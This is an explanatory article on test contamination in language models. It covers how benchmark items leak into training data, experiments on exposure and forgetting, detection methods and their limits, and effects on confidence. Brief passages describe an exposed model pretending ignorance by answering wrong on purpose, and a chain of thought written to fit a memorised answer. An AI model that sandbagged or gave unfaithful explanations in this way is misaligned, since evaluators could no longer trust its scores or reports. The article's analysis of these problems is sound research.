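# Test contamination and whether models can reason as if they had not seen the answers

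## What is test contamination, and what would reasoning without the answer mean?

Test contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. Researchers and companies compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, and models are trained on text largely from the public web, so benchmark questions often end up in the training data. This matters because people use benchmark scores to predict how well a model will do on new questions, and a model that recalls answers can score well without being able to solve new ones.

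The best-known consequence of contamination is an inflated score. Exposure may also change how confident a model is, how hard it judges a question to be and how it explains its answer. These changes matter when someone needs a model to behave as though it did not know the answer, as when an exam board asks it which questions pupils will find hard or a researcher tests a forecasting system on past events.

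### How test items get into training data

The most direct route to contamination is for a copy of the test to enter the training data. Benchmark authors post questions and answer keys online, other people copy them into their own repositories, and the programs that collect web text pick up the copies. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) probed four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, then kept writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, complete with answers, that were not in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

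In one of the GSM8K problems that ERNIE wrote out, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the pupil has to find the total number of bolts, which is 3. GSM8K dates from 2021, so the problem was online well before any current model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which there is little or nothing in its training data.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that deleting every exact copy of a test may still leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and text generated by other models. Text from other models may be less of a danger than it sounds. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* found that when a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, a process called distillation, leaked test answers mostly do not pass to the student. More got through when the researchers widened the gap between a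 benchmark's training questions and its test questions.

Reworded copies of test items are common, at least in public training data. Developers usually filter training data by deleting documents that share a run of words with a test item, which misses paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched the openly published training data of the model Olmo 3. They screened all of the fine-tuning data (text for the later, more targeted stages of training) and 1% of the rest. They found at least one passage with the same meaning for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. A language model made most of these judgements, and humans checked a sample. Many of these passages may not have come from the test. For example, one MBPP exercise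 asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers often write. The search also found exact copies of 70% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for one training stage.

A reworded copy of the robe question might describe a tailor who needs 2 rolls of blue cloth and half as many of white. The answer is still 3, so a model trained on the copy has in effect been given the original. Changing the amount of blue to 6 bolts makes the answer 9 and produces a matched variant, which has the same structure and difficulty but a different answer. General practice is different from exposure to a particular question. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model trained on ten thousand problems in the style of GSM8K may solve the next one because the pattern is familiar, even if that particular problem is new to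 it.

A model can also encounter answers during the test, in the prompt or in a web page it retrieves. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades such leaks by whether the search returns a link that reveals the benchmark's name, the source passage behind a question, or the question together with its answer. These leaks also spoil a score, but they don't change the model, so removing the page removes the answer. When the training data is contaminated, the answer has influenced the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), and nobody can simply remove it.

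### Four things that exposure can change

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model the same way, except that only one version's training data includes the robe question. The question is a seen item for that version, the exposed model, and an unseen item for the other, the unexposed model.

The score is the easiest thing to compare. If we ask each model the question a hundred times, the unexposed model might give the correct answer, 3, sixty times and make mistakes in the rest, such as adding half a bolt and getting 2.5. The exposed model might give the correct answer ninety-eight times.

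Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its answer, or a percentage that it states in words. Researchers judge it by calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. An exposed model that gives 98% confidence in its answer to the robe question is well calibrated on that question, but the figure doesn't show how confident it would be, or should be, about the tailor's next order.

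Judged difficulty is the model's estimate of how hard an item is, such as the share of ten-year-olds who would get it wrong. A child is likely to stumble on the phrase "half that much". A model that also stumbles on it might give a higher estimate than a model that gets the answer immediately, but we would need an experiment to find out.

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Both the exposed and unexposed versions of a model may write that half of 2 is 1 and that 2 and 1 make 3. Those lines may be the calculation in the unexposed model, while the exposed model may have started from a memorised 3 and generated the lines to fit it. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and correct arithmetic does not settle whether it does. Nwadike and colleagues argue that the final answer alone cannot separate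 memorisation from reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate steps, and that evaluators should therefore examine the steps. This is sound advice for unseen items, but for seen items the steps can be memorised too. ERNIE reproduced the published worked solution to the robe question along with the question itself.

### Answer-blind reasoning as a comparison

What would it mean for the exposed model to reason about the robe as if it had never seen the answer? The most useful definition is a comparison with the model that in fact never saw it. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, write *p* for the unexposed model's output distribution on an item, that is, the possible outputs with the probability of each, and *p̄* for the exposed model's. For the robe, *p* might put 0.60 on 3, 0.25 on 2.5 and the remainder on other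 numbers, while *p̄* puts 0.98 on 3. Any attempt to undo the exposure yields a third distribution, *p̂*, and it succeeds if

*p̂*ᵢ ≈ *p*ᵢ for every item *i* in the test.

Sun and colleagues apply this to a model's choice of option in a multiple-choice question, but it can also apply to other outputs, such as a stated confidence, a difficulty rating or an explanation. A model's reasoning is answer-blind if, on an item it has seen, all of these outputs match those of the unexposed model.

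To obtain *p*, they trained both versions themselves. They split MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects, into two random halves. They trained the exposed model on one half and the unexposed model on the other, so that both had practice with the format. The exposed version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.6% on the half it had trained on, while the unexposed version scored 43.4% on that same half. The exposed version scored 42.2% on the half it had not seen. Training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, so the researchers averaged five unexposed runs to get their reference. Outsiders can seldom do this with a commercial model because they have no unexposed version to compare it with, so they rely on matched variants or indirect signs.

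The words "every item" carry much of the definition. Imagine a test of four questions and a correction that brings the exposed model's score down to exactly that of the unexposed one:

| Question | Unexposed model | Exposed model after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robe | right | wrong |
| Second | right | wrong |
| Third | wrong | right |
| Fourth | wrong | right |
| Score | 50% | 50% |

The two models have equal scores but don't agree on any item. The correction removed two answers that the model could have worked out and kept two that it could only have remembered. A test of whether the correction worked therefore has to compare the models' answer distributions item by item. Even an item-by-item tally of right and wrong answers is too coarse, because it would miss differences in probability. Before any correction, both versions favour 3 as the answer to the robe question, one with probability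 0.60 and the other with 0.98, and a tally of preferred answers would show no difference.

The same definition rules out deliberate mistakes. An exposed model told to act ignorant might answer 4 every time. Its probability of giving the right answer is then 0, which is 0.60 below the unexposed model's. Before it began to pretend, the difference was only 0.38. Consistent failure can also reveal knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter right by guessing, and to get none right it has to know which option to avoid.

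### How much exposure it takes

Several groups have deliberately put test questions into training data a known number of times, then compared the results with those for questions they left out or models trained without the test questions. These experiments measure scores and sometimes the loss, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. They don't measure judged difficulty or the faithfulness of explanations.

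In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. With 7 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including four copies of each question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. In a model with 350 million parameters, the gain grew from 11 points with four copies to 51 points with 144.

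Training on more text reduced the advantage from contamination. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on roughly 40 tokens per parameter, but gave no measurable advantage at roughly 300. The reason is forgetting, in which earlier examples have less effect on a model as it trains on new ones. When the researchers put the copies in one early stretch of training, a further stretch five times as long eliminated the accuracy gain from even 144 copies. The later text had to be new, because some of the effect on the loss remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens. They also inserted four copies of several benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

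Models forget training data partly because of weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. With learning rate γ and decay λ, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier steps by (1 − γλ), so over hundreds of thousands of steps that contribution approaches zero. By this estimate, Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. The estimate is rough because early text also affects later training, but in the experiments models forgot faster than the formula predicts.

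A later experiment shows the dilution clearly. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and four copies raised its score by about one point. The earlier model, which was nearly the same size but trained on a thirtieth as much text, had gained 20 points from four copies. In the later model, 144 copies still added 19 points.

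*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in matched pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The same number of copies left weaker traces among 500 billion training tokens than among 100 billion, and copies that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace. Yet in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Paraphrased copies of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, did not help a model answer the original questions, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues raised scores by up to 22 points by fine-tuning on reworded items. The results may differ because fine-tuning comes last and concentrates on a few hundred examples, while *Hubble* scattered its paraphrases through a very large corpus.

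Studies that conclude leakage is harmless and studies that conclude it is ruinous can both be right. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain the effect of leakage by a model's capacity, which is its number of parameters, and its incentive, which is how much it can lower its overall training loss by memorising the test. The incentive depends on the test's share of the training text, which shrinks as the corpus grows if the number of copies stays fixed.

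The effect of contamination also depends on the form of the answer. A slight extra preference for the correct option can improve a model's score on a multiple-choice item, but a written solution has to come out right over tens or hundreds of tokens. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems with full solutions, into the training data. Up to ten copies barely changed the score, but around a hundred raised it sharply. A single copy already lowered the loss, so a model could retain something from the test set even when its score stayed flat. These models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters, and could solve almost none of the problems unaided. The thresholds may well differ for a model that can do some of the mathematics.

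It is less clear whether the forgetting is permanent. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of GSM8K and MBPP near the start of 25 billion tokens of additional training. By the end, exposed and unexposed models scored about the same. They then trained both versions further on clean problems of the same kind, either by fine-tuning on worked answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The gap returned, at more than 2 points in nearly every case and 4 at most. Their error bars leave out variation between training runs, so gaps of this size call for some caution. In the MATH experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning heavily exposed models on clean problems raised their loss on the test. Contamination that enters late, through fine-tuning itself, seems harder to remove. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination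 Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it persisted through later reinforcement learning, while the statistical differences between seen and unseen items, which detection methods rely on, faded.

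## How can an outsider tell that a model has seen a test item?

An outsider usually has only the finished model, not the training data that a developer could search for the test, and so must infer exposure from how the model behaves on the test items. Most methods look for signs of memorisation, such as a question to which the model assigns an unusually high probability or which it can complete from the opening words. Researchers devised the main methods before 2025 and tested them mostly on models they had contaminated themselves. The methods have worked less well on models exposed to test items during ordinary training.

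### Four ways to look for exposure

The oldest method is to compare the test directly with the training data. The auditor cuts each test item into overlapping runs of words and searches the training corpus for them. An item counts as seen if it shares a long enough run, or enough short ones. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) traces large-scale use of the method to 2020, when GPT-3's developers searched its training data for runs of 13 words from test sets. Overlap is still the most direct evidence where the corpus is public, and researchers use it to check other methods. But it misses reworded copies, and outsiders can't use it when a company keeps its training data private.

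Likelihood methods can do without the corpus if the model reveals the probability it gives to each token of a text. Training on a text raises those probabilities. The simplest statistic is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low for predictable text. But plain sentences have low perplexity even if the model never saw them. Min-K%, a method from 2023, therefore looks only at the least predictable tokens. For a text *x* with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, let *M* be the *k*% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, with *k* usually 20. Then

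Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*M*|) Σ_{*i* ∈ *M*} log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

and the auditor counts the text as seen if this average is above a threshold. The idea is that an unseen text nearly always contains a few surprising words, and that training makes even those less surprising.

Suppose the question about the robe is 20 tokens long, so that *M* holds four of them. An unexposed model might give those four probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05, for a score of −3.9. An exposed model might give them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, for a score of −1.2. A threshold of −2.5 would separate the two. The auditor has to set the threshold using items known to be seen or unseen, and these must resemble the test, or the threshold will reflect a difference in style. Some versions compare the score with that of a reference model to allow for text that is easy to predict, but this only helps if the reference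 model has not seen the item.

Likelihood methods have worked well when researchers fine-tune small models on test items. Sela trained a 410-million-parameter model on one, five or ten copies of items from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, using three kinds of fine-tuning. Perplexity exceeded 55% accuracy, the study's threshold for beating chance, in 26 of the 27 conditions, and Min-K% did so in 25. These methods are harder to use on commercial models because many no longer reveal the full probabilities. Rewording the items can also weaken detection. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried a detector that counts an item as seen if the model finds it more predictable than at least 90% of altered copies. On Qwen2.5-Math, it counted 73% of the original MATH items as seen but only 19% of the paraphrased ones. The detector's threshold for calling a benchmark contaminated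 is 85% of items, so it would not have flagged either version.

Completion tests need only the model's text. The auditor supplies the first part of a question, asks the model to continue, and measures how closely the continuation matches the real one. A common measure is ROUGE-L, based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a sign of exposure. In a variant for multiple-choice tests, the auditor hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. A model can work out the right answer, but working out which wrong answers the test writers chose is much harder. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, recounts that in an early study, GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly for 57% of the MMLU questions.

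If a model can continue a test item exactly and at length, that is hard to explain unless it has seen the item, but a model may have learned from an item it can't recite. This test also requires the auditor to have the same wording as the training data. When Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each GSM8K question, the best of 16 continuations had a ROUGE-L score of 0.55 for the original questions and 0.21 for paraphrases.

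The fourth method looks for low variety across repeated answers. Its name is CDD, for Contamination Detection via output Distribution, and it dates from 2024. The auditor first records the answer *s*₀ that the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The auditor then draws *n* further answers, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, with some randomness, and counts how many are nearly the same as *s*₀:

Peak(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[ED(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) ≤ α·*l*].

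Here ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. *l* is the length of the longest answer, and α is usually 0.05, so if the longest answer has 100 tokens, two answers can differ by up to five edits and still count as near-copies. **1** is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Under the original rule, an item counts as seen if the peak is above 0.01. With 50 samples, a single near-copy is enough, since 1/50 is 0.02.

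The inventors of CDD reported that it beat earlier methods by 21–30% on models with 7 billion parameters. In Sela's experiments it beat chance in only 7 of the 27 conditions, even though Sela chose the threshold that suited it best. When fine-tuning on ten copies of the GSM8K items adjusted about 0.2% of the model's parameters, CDD was right 51% of the time and perplexity 78%. When fine-tuning adjusted about 6%, CDD reached 92%. The method works only if training has made the model's answers nearly identical, and a model can learn from an item long before that happens. CDD can also wrongly flag a coding task the model has not seen because, as Lan and colleagues point out, strict syntax leaves little room for variety in code.

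Other detectors measure shifts in a model's confidence, or cut off or look inside its written reasoning.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recent finding of contamination came from prompting models to recall test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examined 500 programming tasks that the company had released in August 2024. Each task comes from a reported issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to problems with the models or with the benchmark.

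The benchmark was partly at fault. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. One task is to add type hints to the diagrams that a tool called Pylint draws. Its tests fail unless the model creates a function named get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name, so exposure is especially helpful on flawed tasks like this one.

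OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, original fix and tests, then had 15 turns to get details from the other model. It could change its instructions and questions as it went, and could supply the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff read the transcripts they later published. All three models reproduced parts of the original fixes or the task descriptions.

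Some published examples are more convincing than others. In the clearest, Gemini received only an identifier and produced the description of a fault in how Django, a web framework, checks usernames, then the complete fix with the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a hint about a needless database query when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition that the fix adds, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact fix, which is a slight overstatement because GPT-5.2 put the condition before the lines that look for the username under another name, where it could block a valid login.

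Claude Opus 4.5 received an identifier and a short summary of an issue in Astropy, a library for astronomers. The model named the right file and quoted the lines that the fix removed, along with the comment above them. Those lines were already in Astropy's public code before the fix, and the benchmark gives that code to every model. Quoting them from memory shows familiarity with Astropy but is weaker evidence that the model had seen the fix.

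OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning drew on later release notes. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and found fewer and milder cases. No model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The company has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advises other developers to do the same.

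The audit shows that models had seen test items, but not how much any model's score depended on it. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it doesn't say how much more likely, or how many tasks were contaminated. Recitation is also an imperfect guide to whether a model used a fix during the test. A model may recite the fix after 15 turns of coaxing and still fail to recall it during the test, or it may use a detail of the fix during the test without being able to recite the whole.

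Even if we knew exactly which test items a model had seen, we would not know how many points to take off its score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four options. Only a private record determined the right option, so nobody could work it out from the task. Singh then trained two versions of each model, showing each version the records for one half of the tasks, 32 times in each of two formats. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points over the 25% expected from guessing. The models still chose wrongly about two-thirds of the time or more on tasks whose answers they had seen. The size of the effect depends partly on Singh's settings, which applied the trained changes at between 28% and 44% of full strength, so it is not an estimate for commercial models.

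### Contamination that nobody planted

Planted contamination may be easier to find than the accidental kind, because researchers tend to add many copies of the test items late in training. Mathis tested detectors on naturally occurring contamination, using MathCONTA, a dataset of 100 mathematics problems with solutions. Fifty come word for word from OpenWebMath, a public collection of 6.3 million web pages on mathematics. The other 50 are new problems of similar type and difficulty, which Mathis wrote, adapted, translated from printed German textbooks or took from posts that appeared after the models' training. Each half contains 12 word problems, 28 competition problems and 10 from a mathematics forum.

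Mathis used four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three were trained on data that included OpenWebMath. The developers of the fourth, DeepSeekMath, used OpenWebMath to find similar pages but have not published their full corpus, so its exposure can only be inferred. Mathis set the thresholds for six types of detector on 70 of the problems, then tested the detectors on the remaining 30, where guessing would be right half the time.

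None of these methods did significantly better than guessing. With results from the four models pooled, Min-K% had the highest accuracy at 56% (95% confidence interval 48% to 64%). A completion test scored 53% and CDD scored 48%. Adjusting the detectors to each model separately gave a top score of 63%, and a majority vote among them reached at most 57%.

With only 30 test problems, the experiment could easily have missed a weak signal. The interval around that 63% runs from 47% to 80%. The pooled figures rest on 120 results, but these come from the same 30 problems, so they provide less certainty than 120 independent results would. Even the top of the interval is well below the accuracy of over 90% that the same kinds of detector have reached on heavily fine-tuned models.

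One possible reason the detectors couldn't identify the seen problems is that the models retained little trace of them. A page that appears once or a few times among trillions of tokens may have almost no lasting effect on a model, as the experiments on forgetting suggest. In that case, seeing the problems might not have helped the models much either. They solved 28% of the seen problems and 20% of the new ones, but the sample is too small to distinguish this difference from chance. MathCONTA therefore doesn't settle whether seeing the problems raised the score.

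Since one item gives a weak signal, newer methods pool evidence from a whole test. The leading example, dataset inference, calculates several likelihood scores for each item in the suspect set and in a reference set that the model has not seen. It combines the scores with a simple classifier, then uses held-back items to test whether the suspect set looks more familiar to the model than the reference set. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this and two other pooled methods on 25 models whose exposure they could establish. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

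Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference on OLMo 2, whose published training data includes the training questions from GSM8K but not those from MMLU or DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. They used the test questions from each benchmark as the reference set. For all three sizes of the model, the results indicated that it had trained on the training questions of all three benchmarks, which was wrong for MMLU and DROP. These errors probably arose because training and test questions differ slightly in style or difficulty, and the method treated that difference as evidence of exposure.

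Another method generates its own reference set, but a typical benchmark has too little text to train the generator. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 documents per dataset, and in 23 when the generator was trained on nearly all of the text in each collection.

### Why reasoning models are harder to check

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, make detection even harder. A developer can train one on test questions with worked solutions that outsiders never see, so an outsider can score only the question and what the model writes now, which may differ from the solutions it trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors under these conditions, in two experiments with deliberate contamination.

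Both experiments used six benchmarks, four of mathematics competitions and two of harder scientific and quantitative questions. The researchers put half of each benchmark's questions into the training data and held out the rest. They scored each question by averaging a detector's results over eight of the model's responses. They judged the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

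The first experiment turned an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on 10,000 unrelated problems and three copies of each chosen test question, with solutions written by a stronger model. The resulting model averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a version trained only on the unrelated problems. Some detectors worked at this point: Min-K% had an AUROC of 75%, and LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, reached 89%. The completion test and CDD were already close to guessing, at 53% and 56%.

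After reinforcement learning on fresh problems, Min-K% fell to 61% and LiRA to 80%. With more reinforcement learning, the detection methods that use no reference model fell almost to chance. The contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same later training.

The researchers traced the detectors' decline to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model. Their analysis suggests that clipping narrows the gap in probability between answers to seen and unseen questions because it has more effect on correct answers to unseen questions, which vary more. With clipping switched off, a detector based on average log-probability lost 2 points of AUROC instead of 14. Further fine-tuning on clean problems did not hide the contamination, so more training alone does not explain the decline.

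In the second experiment, the researchers took four models that could already reason and contaminated them in a final training step by fine-tuning them only on the chosen test questions with chains of thought. The table gives the average results.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Min-K% AUROC | LiRA AUROC | CDD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 62% | 61% | 56% |
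| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 55% | 63% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 60% | 66% | 51% |

The scores rose by 3 to 12 points, while the detectors did little better than guessing. Results for individual benchmarks are noisy, since three of the six have only 30 or 40 questions, but the detectors' averages are low for every model.

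The likely reason is that the training also affected questions it did not include. The models gave higher probability to their answers on both halves of the benchmarks, by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that the models learned ways of reasoning that also work on similar questions, rather than memorising particular solutions. If so, part of the rise in score may be real improvement rather than inflation.

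It also exposes a weakness in any detector that compares seen with unseen items within a single model. When training changes the model's behavior on both in the same way, the comparison shows no difference. Only a comparison with the unexposed model would show the change.

### What a positive and a negative result license

A positive result from a completion test can be strong evidence that the model has seen an item. The evidence is strongest when the model reproduces a long passage that the auditor did not supply, that nobody could work out from the question, and that appears only in the test. Gemini's recitation of the Django task comes close to meeting these conditions. A positive result from a likelihood method is weaker evidence. It shows that the suspect items look more familiar to the model than the reference items, but the auditor still has to rule out other explanations, such as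 simpler wording. Neither kind of result measures how much exposure raised the score.

A negative result can mean that the model is clean or that the method was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many items an auditor needs to tell these apart. Let α be the share of the test that the model has seen. Let *e* be the difference between the average detector scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the scores among unseen items. To catch contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly

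*m* ≈ (2.49 / (α*e*))²

items. Halving the share of seen items therefore quadruples the number needed. The formula is optimistic. In all nine cases where Shihab and colleagues checked it against direct trials, the auditor needed more items than it predicted.

They also measured the difference in scores for several kinds of leak. They continued training a model with 160 million parameters, adding four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a reading test, and compared it with a run that had no added items. They repeated this with five random seeds, using the average loss as the detector. The last column below shows what the formula gives, based on their results, for a test of which the model has seen a tenth.

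| What leaked | Difference in standard deviations | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 | about 600 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | about 1,300 |
| The same words in a different order | 0.44 | about 3,200 |
| Answers alone | none found | no useful estimate |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and many mathematics competitions have 30 questions or fewer. On tests of that size, a detector of this kind could miss even exact copies of a tenth of the items. The figures come from one small model and would differ for others, and the amount of leaked text varied between rows. The result for answers alone still matters, because a leaked answer key is enough to spoil a test.

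A negative result therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how large a leak the method could have found. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, also recommends recording the kind of contamination sought, the auditor's access, the items used to set the threshold, the false alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's knowledge cutoff. It adds that a clean result may not hold for the next model, whose training data may include the test.

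Researchers studying how exposure affects a model can draw more reliable conclusions if they don't have to rely on a detector. They can put the items into the training data themselves, or use a model with a public corpus and search it. For a commercial model, comparing dates is often the best they can do. The model probably hasn't seen an item written after its knowledge cutoff, but an earlier date shows only that it could have seen the item.

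## Does having seen an item make a model more confident?

Many researchers expect exposure to a test to make a model more confident, and some detection methods depend on this effect. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tests models on questions from 2015 that were almost certainly in their training data, and says that this exposure "likely inflates confidence levels", but does not measure the effect. The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of confidence. Training a model on an answer raises the probability of that answer's tokens by design. There is some evidence that it also makes the model more likely to judge its own answer correct, but almost none about how it affects the confidence percentage that the model states in words.

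### Three measures called confidence

Suppose a model answers 3 to the question about the robe. Its answer probability is the probability it assigned to the token "3", say 0.98. This probability depends partly on format, since a model that would almost always give 3 as its answer may still divide its probability between "3", "three" and "The answer is".

A researcher can also show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of "yes". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced this measure, P(True), and found encouraging calibration on a range of tasks.

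Stated confidence is the percentage a model gives when asked how confident it is. It is the only one of the three measures that doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it is coarse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked six chat models about life expectancy, and 91% of the confidence figures the models gave were multiples of 5%. Stated confidence may also change with the instructions, for example if the prompt tells the model to pretend its knowledge ends at an earlier date.

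These measures can give different results for the same model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares them using the Brier score, an average squared error for which lower is better. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored 0.17 with P(True) and 0.27 with stated confidence. The model gpt-oss-20b did better with stated confidence, scoring 0.12 compared with 0.24 for P(True).

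Answer probability is especially hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing first. Michael and colleagues found that it tended to be higher than stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. But they measured it after the chain of thought, which often states the answer, and by then the final token is nearly certain even if the model was uncertain about the answer.

### PaCoST: confidence before and after rewording

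Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, turned the expected effect into a test for contamination. They assume that a model is more confident about a question in the wording it trained on than in a new wording. For each test question *x*ᵢ, another model writes a reworded version *x*′ᵢ with the same answer. The model under test, *M*, answers both versions and then judges each of its own answers, which gives two values of P(True):

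*c*ᵢ = P(Yes | *x*ᵢ, *M*(*x*ᵢ)) and *c*′ᵢ = P(Yes | *x*′ᵢ, *M*(*x*′ᵢ)).

Let *d*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ − *c*′ᵢ be the difference for one question. With *n* questions, an average difference *d̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the paired t-statistic is

*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*n*).

A one-sided test then gives *p*, the probability of a *t* at least this large if the model were really no more confident about the originals. Zhang and colleagues call the benchmark contaminated if *p* is below 0.05.

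The test can flag a benchmark even when the gap is small. In a hypothetical benchmark of 400 questions, the average P(True) is 0.80 for the originals and 0.78 for the reworded versions. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, *t* is 0.02 / (0.20 / 20) = 2 and *p* is about 0.02, so the test would flag the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models whose exposure they controlled. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the answers to 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that was released after both models. On those questions, *p* was 6 × 10⁻⁸ for Llama and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Mistral. On 400 questions left out of the training, it was 0.92 for Llama and 0.75 for Mistral. Neither model had shown a significant difference before the fine-tuning.

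This is good evidence that training on an item can raise P(True) for the original wording relative to a new one. It doesn't show by how much, because the study reports *p*-values and not average confidence. Answer probability was less useful, because the fine-tuned Llama replied with a single letter and gave it a probability of around 0.99999 whether it was right or wrong. Before fine-tuning, it had written longer replies, so part of the rise in answer probability came from learning the format.

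PaCoST's weak point is that rewording can change a model's confidence even when the model has seen neither version. In the WMDP experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the original Llama with five random seeds, and *p* for the 400 left-out questions ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. A one-sided *p* of 0.99 is the same as 0.01 in a test for the opposite effect, so rewording seems to have made this unexposed model more confident. If rewording made an unexposed model less confident on another benchmark, the result would look like contamination. Human annotators also rejected about a tenth of a sample of rewordings because the new version changed the meaning or merely copied the original.

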